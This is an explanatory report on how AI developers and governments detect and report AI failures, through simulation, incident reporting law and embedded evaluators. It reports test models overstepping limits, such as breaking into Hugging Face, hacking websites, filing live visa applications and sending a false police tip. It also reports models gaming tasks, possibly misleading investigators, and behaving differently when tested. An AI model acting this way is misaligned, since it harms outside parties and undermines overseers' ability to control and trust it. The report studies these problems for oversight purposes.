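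Calculator hacking is still a good example for the developer's side. A user who gets a correct sum has little reason to complain, but the developer can inspect the model's reasoning and tool use. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's automated search found it when later run on a simulation of that release.

The value of the forecasts depends on what they are compared with. For prohibited content, when a behaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. On average, though, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the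 11 whose rates changed substantially. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change, so these figures do not show how often a predicted increase would be a false alarm.

The method has a clearer advantage over tests that a model can recognise, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified nearly all of the traditional tests.

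Hospitals should be cautious about relying on the published accuracy. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and traffic from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A discharge-summary tool would usually fall into the last group. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault in one discharge letter out of 50,000 is common enough to measure if the sample contains only discharge letters, but if they make up 1% of the sample, the fault appears once in 5 million messages and the simulation will probably miss it.

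Systems that act through other software are harder to replay, because that software's replies depend on files and services that keep changing. OpenAI tried replaying 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, using another model to imitate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code as it then stood, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI had all this material because the sessions were its own. To do the same for a hospital, it would need something like a copy of the hospital's records system.

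Replaying conversations would still not reveal the warfarin fault if the tool never read the dosing form. The saved input would lack the drug, so the new model would omit it as the old one had, and checking the letter against the input would find nothing wrong. Replaying would help if a new version of the model began to drop medicines that it did receive, because the developer could discover this before the new version drafted any patient's letter.

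### What does not reach the developer

Even complete logs end when the conversation does, so the tool's record of the warfarin letter would not show that the patient later returned to hospital. A developer could pay hospitals to link drafts to later admissions, but it would need permission to use the records, and patients return to hospital for many reasons besides errors in a letter. Staff corrections are cheaper to collect and arrive sooner, but they show only the errors staff noticed.

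Many organisations also refuse to let a developer keep their data. The Groningen hospital's arrangement barred outside companies from reading its drafts. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and responses for 30 days, because some misuse can be seen only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them.

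OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) set out an alternative in August. Automated checks run on content that either the customer stores or OpenAI stores encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. In September, after discussions with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a similar system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps the 30-day rule as the default but offers eligible customers an exemption until that system is ready.

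These systems partly answer the objection, because a developer can analyze data where it is held instead of collecting it. A check that compared every draft with the dosing form could run inside the hospital and report only that a drug was missing. But someone would first have to know that the dosing form mattered, and the companies designed their current systems to detect misuse, not clinical mistakes. An engineer could also learn little about the cause from a category and a severity rating, and would need the hospital's cooperation to find it.

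A developer may also fail to monitor the traffic it is free to examine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons had not protected the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of exchanges the system would have flagged.

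Anthropic's monitoring had missed the failure for eleven months, but Anthropic still had the transcripts and could have a model search them afterwards. The model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a further 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could not have investigated this way for a customer whose data it did not keep. But records help only if someone decides to review them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points to another lapse, in which models under test at Anthropic had unintended access to the internet and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its old test records.

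The developer's position is weakest with models whose weights anyone can download, which many companies now use. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers and send the developer nothing, and the developer may not know the hospital uses it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that these models make it harder for developers to observe incidents. The 40 cases a year across 200 hospitals would still occur, but would no longer pass through one company's servers.

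Downloadable weights also weaken the argument about repair. An organisation with enough skill can retrain the model itself, and a correction from the original developer reaches only the organisations that choose to install it. A company may still be able to see failures across many organisations if it hosts the model for them, or if it makes the discharge-summary tool and collects its own telemetry. Otherwise the organisations that run the model have to report the failures, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

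## The case for reporting incidents to a public body

A public body could collect reports about every company's AI systems, including those that run on downloaded models and send nothing back to the models' developers. It could also hear from people who are not the developer's customers, such as the woman who stopped taking warfarin, or her family doctor.

In the earlier example of a rare fault, pharmacists at 200 hospitals would find 18 cases a year between them. If the hospitals reported a third of these, the public body would receive six similar reports, and someone reading all six could ask whether they had a common cause.

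A public body could also compare companies. Suppose it receives 30 reports of drugs left out by one discharge-summary tool and 20 of drugs left out by another. If the first tool drafted 3 million summaries and the second 500,000, the rates are 10 and 40 per million, so the tool with fewer reports may be the worse one. Neither developer could work this out alone, because neither has its rival's figures. The public body would have to get the number of summaries from the developers and check that the second tool's users were not just more likely to report omissions.

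In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for "adverse event" reporting, a term from medicine for collecting reports of harm that may be linked to a product. Regulators know much less about AI systems than the companies do. A company that reports periodically on its own risks chooses which ones to discuss, but it has less discretion with an adverse event report, which starts from something that has happened. The reports could also show that existing law already covers some harms, or that others are rarer than people feared, before lawmakers turn to costlier rules such as licensing. Cost matters because the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion.

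### Who reports, and what counts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* looks for lessons in nine American industries. It uses pesticides as an example of wide coverage, since farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories each learn of different harms and so all take part in a large reporting network. Knowledge of AI failures is probably at least as scattered. Volunteer projects such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, but they lack the AI industry's support and often the details that would explain a failure.

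Incident reporting can help people learn from failures and hold someone responsible for them. These two purposes often conflict, because a hospital will describe its mistakes less frankly to an office that can fine it. Few reporting systems achieve both, so an industry may need several. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without the power to punish are better suited to receiving voluntary reports. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make their own work look bad.

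Gailmard and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and users and other companies could report anything else voluntarily. Requiring deployers to report too would have a precedent, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports on medical devices from both manufacturers and the facilities that use the devices. Voluntary channels alone may bring in few reports. One analysis found that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database were compulsory ones from device manufacturers.

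Hospitals already know how to report to a health regulator, so Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing channels and have agencies alert each other to relevant incidents. This works for a fault in a hospital tool but less well for one in the underlying model, which might appear as a missing drug in one agency's files and a missing contract clause in another's. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard to combine the data.

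The definition of a reportable event matters as much as who reports. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. A rule that covered only major harm would therefore exclude almost all such incidents, including the missing warfarin that the pharmacist caught on a weekday, which had the same cause as the Saturday error. But a very low threshold can make important reports hard to find among complaints, so Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow list of reportable events and widen it as whoever collects the reports gains experience.

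Companies can exploit a vague or badly drawn reporting threshold. When the US road safety regulator did not make clear which documents car manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems under investigation concerned safety, and one later issued a recall for those same problems. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

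A short deadline produces an early warning, but usually before anyone knows the cause. The usual solution is a brief notice followed by a fuller report, which the EU AI Act allows. For the warfarin error, the first notice could cover only the fact that a drug was missing, and the later report could add the explanation about the dosing form.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline from discovery might not have shortened the two-month delay that the police criticised.

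### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, handed the system to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes details that could identify the person reporting and regularly publishes warnings about the hazards it finds. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone. Gailmard and colleagues list immunity from FAA enforcement, including the suspension of a pilot's licence, among the protections for people who report.

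Immunity gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude might think there is a one in ten chance that the FAA will notice. Without immunity, reporting the mistake would make discovery certain, so the pilot is safer saying nothing. With immunity, a report takes a few minutes and protects the pilot if the FAA does notice. The same system has revealed hazards that no other source had.

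In a confidential system, staff can also ask the reporter questions before removing their name. An anonymous system would be a poor way to learn about a fault like the missing warfarin, because the first report would leave out the fact that explains it and staff could not follow up.

Copying the aviation system does not guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a similar system for near misses, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry from the start, and some of its other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives two reasons to doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have: they compete intensely and have been reluctant to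 share technical information.

These objections apply mainly to developers. A pharmacist or doctor is more like a pilot, a professional who fears blame for a mistake. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for use in court. So the aviation model may work better for the people who use AI than for the companies that build it. But a pilot is on the plane, and so has a strong reason to prevent the next accident even without the threat of punishment, while a faulty letter endangers only the patient.

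Immunity for a company also has greater drawbacks. A frank report would set out what failed and when the company knew, which, as Hoefer observes, is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. If neither could use the report, injured people might go without compensation. Without any protection, though, firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A possible compromise is to keep the report out of court but leave the hospital's and developer's ordinary records available, so that the patient with the clot could still bring a claim.

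### From a report to a repair

Reports alone would not show why the warfarin was missing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate. It lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations, and they have a reason to cooperate because they get access to the findings. An equivalent body for AI could examine both the hospital's dosing form and the developer's tool.

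The body would then have to pass on what it learned. The US cybersecurity agency CISA offers an encouraging example. Gailmard and colleagues report that a pilot scheme begun in 2022 warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their software, and that this led to the repair of more than 3 million weaknesses. Faults in AI tools may be harder to act on, because a company can often tell from a version number whether its software is vulnerable, but a warning about warfarin would require each hospital to check how it stores prescriptions.

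Some faults will appear in several countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when a national authority should raise an AI incident with other countries, and proposed eight.

### The rules in December 2026

The table gives the position for each set of rules.

| Rules | Who has to report | What deployers and users can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers | Deployers must alert the developer and the authorities; anyone may complain about a suspected breach of the Act | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 for some systems and 2028 for others |
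| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Developers | This duty gives them no channel of their own | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Anyone may report, but the state need not review the report | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The duty to report does not extend to them | Passed in 2026 |
| White House process | Developers | The planned process is for AI companies | Under design |

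The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering a case like the missing warfarin. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for the authorities and a way to make developers take responsibility. A serious incident includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to someone's health. A letter that caused a patient to stop a drug could qualify, but the weekday near miss would not. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says industry has widely criticized the Act for leaving many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

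None of this helps a hospital yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, with other systems following later. Even then, these duties, including the deployer's duty to alert the authorities, would apply to a discharge-summary tool only if the Act classed it as high-risk.

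The Act's separate duties for the largest general-purpose models already apply. Their developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a code of practice sets out what this involves, from tracking relevant information to taking corrective action, and covers a model's whole life, including before release. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act.

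California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report confidentially through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

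A pharmacist could therefore send California a report about warfarin, but the state would probably not pursue it. The law requires the form to include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a drug missing from one patient's letter does not qualify. The law covers deaths and injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its remaining category covers models that deceive their developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to events that actually cause harm.

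Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and accepts that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. Collecting evidence is less than oversight, however, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

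New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law use the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York also created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the act.

There is no equivalent federal law. Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company which discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody loses data or money. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website instead of a practice copy. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

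Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance that month. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions, without instructions to do so, that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set. An incident need not harm outsiders to qualify, and the guidance also provides channels for reporting near misses. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, work out what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The definition would cover events that the state laws miss, but it would not cover a case in which a tool stays within its limits and never receives a patient's warfarin record.

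The federal government is also considering the aviation bargain. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. NASA's system earned trust partly because NASA was separate from the regulator, and the federal AI centre may lack that separation. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials work in an independent division of the Commerce Department but were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

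### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had detected the breach itself and announced it five days earlier, which supports the argument for hearing from affected people and organisations. The incident also shows a limit on what they can report, since a victim may not know whose model was responsible or whether it was being tested.

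California did not require a report. At a hearing in August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law might not apply. Nobody had suffered the kind of harm that three of its four categories require. The remaining category has three conditions, all of which must hold:

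- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This was uncertain, because the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception happened outside a test designed to produce it. This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company.
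- The incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This was the hardest to establish, as the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate before it can tell whether these conditions hold, when a report is meant to start that investigation. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose failures of safety and security. This seems a better test for a short first notice, which places little burden on the company. The stricter definition could then determine which cases call for more demanding disclosure.

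A report under SB 53 would not have explained much anyway. The law requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials would also want to know how OpenAI detected the breach, whether there had been earlier warnings and how quickly it alerted Hugging Face. OpenAI later let METR, an outside evaluator, conduct a limited inquiry. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law.

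In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other. Notifying the regulator therefore may not stop other companies from making the same mistake.

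GovAI makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish reliably which AI agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
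6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would remove much of the doubt about whether a developer has to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The third and fifth would help investigators explain such an incident, and the fourth would help a victim who does not know where an attack came from. The safe harbour raises the same problem as immunity in aviation, and a trial would show whether it leads companies to report more. GovAI's last recommendation is the closest to oversight, because it tracks a failure until it is repaired.

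### Smaller models and agents

All seven recommendations concern the developers of the most advanced models. Matias and Zhang argue that rules of this kind miss much of the danger. New York's law determines which models it covers by the cost of training them and the computing power used. These are poor guides to what a model can do once someone gives it tools and lets it act as an agent. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the agents people downloaded were meant to operate in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a self-spreading computer worm.

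Matias and Zhang would decide which systems to cover by how independently each one acts, what tools it can use and where people use it. The discharge-summary tool acts with little independence, since a doctor signs every letter, but its use in a hospital could bring it within the rules. For the warfarin fault, their proposed supply-chain reporting would involve the hospital, the company that built the tool and the company that trained the model.

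Wider coverage would include many organisations that have never reported an AI incident and have little reason to start. Matias and Zhang want the state to reduce the burden of reporting, set common standards for reports and investigations, and document conflicts of interest. They warn that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting.

A developer can easily tell whether a threshold based on training costs applies. A rule based on where a system is used is much harder to apply, because nobody has a list of the hospitals, banks and schools that run a downloaded model. Reports from those organisations would be one way to start compiling it.

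## The case for placing outside evaluators on site

When a developer reports a critical safety incident to California, the state receives only a few basic facts. An official who wants to know whether anyone had noticed warning signs must write back and wait. An evaluator working in the developer's office could ask an engineer the same day, look at the log the engineer mentions, and ask about anything odd in it.

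Someone who reads a company's documents sees only what its staff thought worth writing down. The engineer, for example, learned of the loose screws on the placing machine only by visiting the factory. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer, are meant to have the same advantage. At its fullest, their access resembles an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements in autumn 2026.

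### What a finished model cannot show

Until recently, developers often gave outside testers only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models work covertly against their developers, thinks this is too late and too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

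- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A model with aims its developer did not intend might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testers who have only the model cannot check whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it, or what happens after an alarm.
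- A model may recognise that it is under test and behave differently.

Apollo Research adds that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. That is a good argument for giving outsiders access sooner, but they would not necessarily need to be on site. A developer could send them early versions of a model and its training records.

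Evaluators need to be on site mainly because staff may not follow written procedures. A policy may require staff to investigate every alarm, while the staff know they have stopped checking one noisy kind. Secrecy is another reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company can show that information to evaluators in private and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic says it aims to "close the gap" between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands.

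Access alone will not close that gap. Anthropic says evaluators also need expertise and independence, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who wants tests that others can repeat. On-site evaluation has difficulty meeting that standard. What an evaluator learns from a month of conversations may be correct, but nobody else can repeat those conversations to check it.

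### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, has the fullest access so far. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

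Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. Examples include customers' data, confidential legal communications and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian report on the announcement (Sizov, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture a month earlier. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should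 report it.

OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they examine | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Tools like those of the company's risk teams; narrow redactions, no veto |
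| Accenture at Anthropic | A team led by Faculty | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Many details still undecided in September 2026; Anthropic describes embedded evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own controls or their successors' | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
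| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

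(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model rather than its answers.)

Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI is narrower than METR's with Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings.

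Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is useful because readers can tell whether Transluce found nothing or was unable to look. Apollo Research has a similar right, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes permission to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

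Another condition limits the advantage of being able to ask questions. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks in August, Apollo Research can ask for the monitor's records and publish any gap it finds in them, or it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule gives some protection against publishing gossip or a misunderstanding, but it may also keep an unrecorded fact from the public even after an outsider has heard it.

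The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz is clearly right about the access itself, since Transluce agrees. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug a training run, which may well make the model safer, but most of its findings will go to the people it would be overseeing.

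The terms also differ on payment. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Accenture is paid. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

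More companies will soon have outside assessors of some kind. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. An outside auditor need not work on site, so those hired to meet the deadline may read documents more than they ask questions.

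### Two days that became six

The best evidence of what being on site adds comes from METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, conducted before any of these agreements existed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at its offices for two days at the end of July. It then invited them back twice, for two days each time.

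Both return visits addressed problems left unresolved by the previous visit. After the first, the investigators had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them, so they returned on August 5 to resolve these and run more experiments. In their second private report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI brought them back on August 15 to work with a broader set.

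At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. On the third visit OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler and wider search, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR estimated that this covered slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. The original selection was reasonable, but it reflected what OpenAI already thought had happened. An outsider who worked off site from only the first 285 transcripts would have written a report based on that assumption.

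METR's visits resemble the engineers' trips between laboratory and factory. The engineers averaged about 1.3 factory visits per problem, while METR needed three visits for one incident. In both cases, people learned what to ask only by looking at what they had. METR's investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how they had built the datasets. METR did not realise until the third visit that it had mistaken a name that appeared throughout the records for a phase of a project.

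METR's position was weaker than the engineers' in one way. The engineers could repair the machine, but METR's inquiry covered only seven questions and a period that OpenAI had defined, from June 26 to July 13. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for repair, and a later compromise of its systems. The inquiry therefore did not test whether the company's procedures had worked, which Apollo Research says is one of the things outsiders most need to be on site to see.

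Being on site also did not give the investigators enough time to read all the transcripts. Even if all three had spent all six days reading, each would have had to get through about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They relied instead on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was itself under investigation, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Once it missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

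OpenAI paid no fee for the inquiry but provided about $400,000 worth of access to its models. By the last visit, it had also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR acknowledges that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help. A public body that received the same transcripts would also need resources on this scale.

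METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

### A number just below two

METR's work at Anthropic tested a claim the company had already made publicly. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The pace of research matters for oversight because faster development leaves less time to examine one model before the next arrives.

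Anthropic also gave METR a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. In the private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the report's numbers, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

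According to Brinsa, METR suggested the public report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as roughly twofold instead of less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the level Anthropic had set as an early warning.

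The gap between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. The public wording hid how close to 2 Anthropic thought it might be. Readers told "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, whereas "roughly 2, and possibly more" would have led them to ask about the warning level straight away.

METR then made its own estimate. From August 12 to October 29 it had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and researchers who could explain them. Most of the METR team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and results, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. But Brinsa reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised the team.

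It is hard to say how much METR's proximity contributed to this. METR calculated the 1.97 figure from numbers in a confidential document, which it could have read anywhere. Anthropic announced the employee-like access only on October 15, two weeks before the period ended. METR also worked from records and interviews, and neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to.

Talking to staff did help with the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. But staff accounts can also mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. How fast employees work is different from how fast models improve, and an evaluator who confused the two would have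 reported six times METR's figure.

The public could check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

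### Distance in banking

Economists have studied whether it matters how close a bank examiner is, which bears on Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised increased their leverage. They relied more on borrowed money and less on their owners' capital, which makes a bank more likely to fail when its loans go bad.

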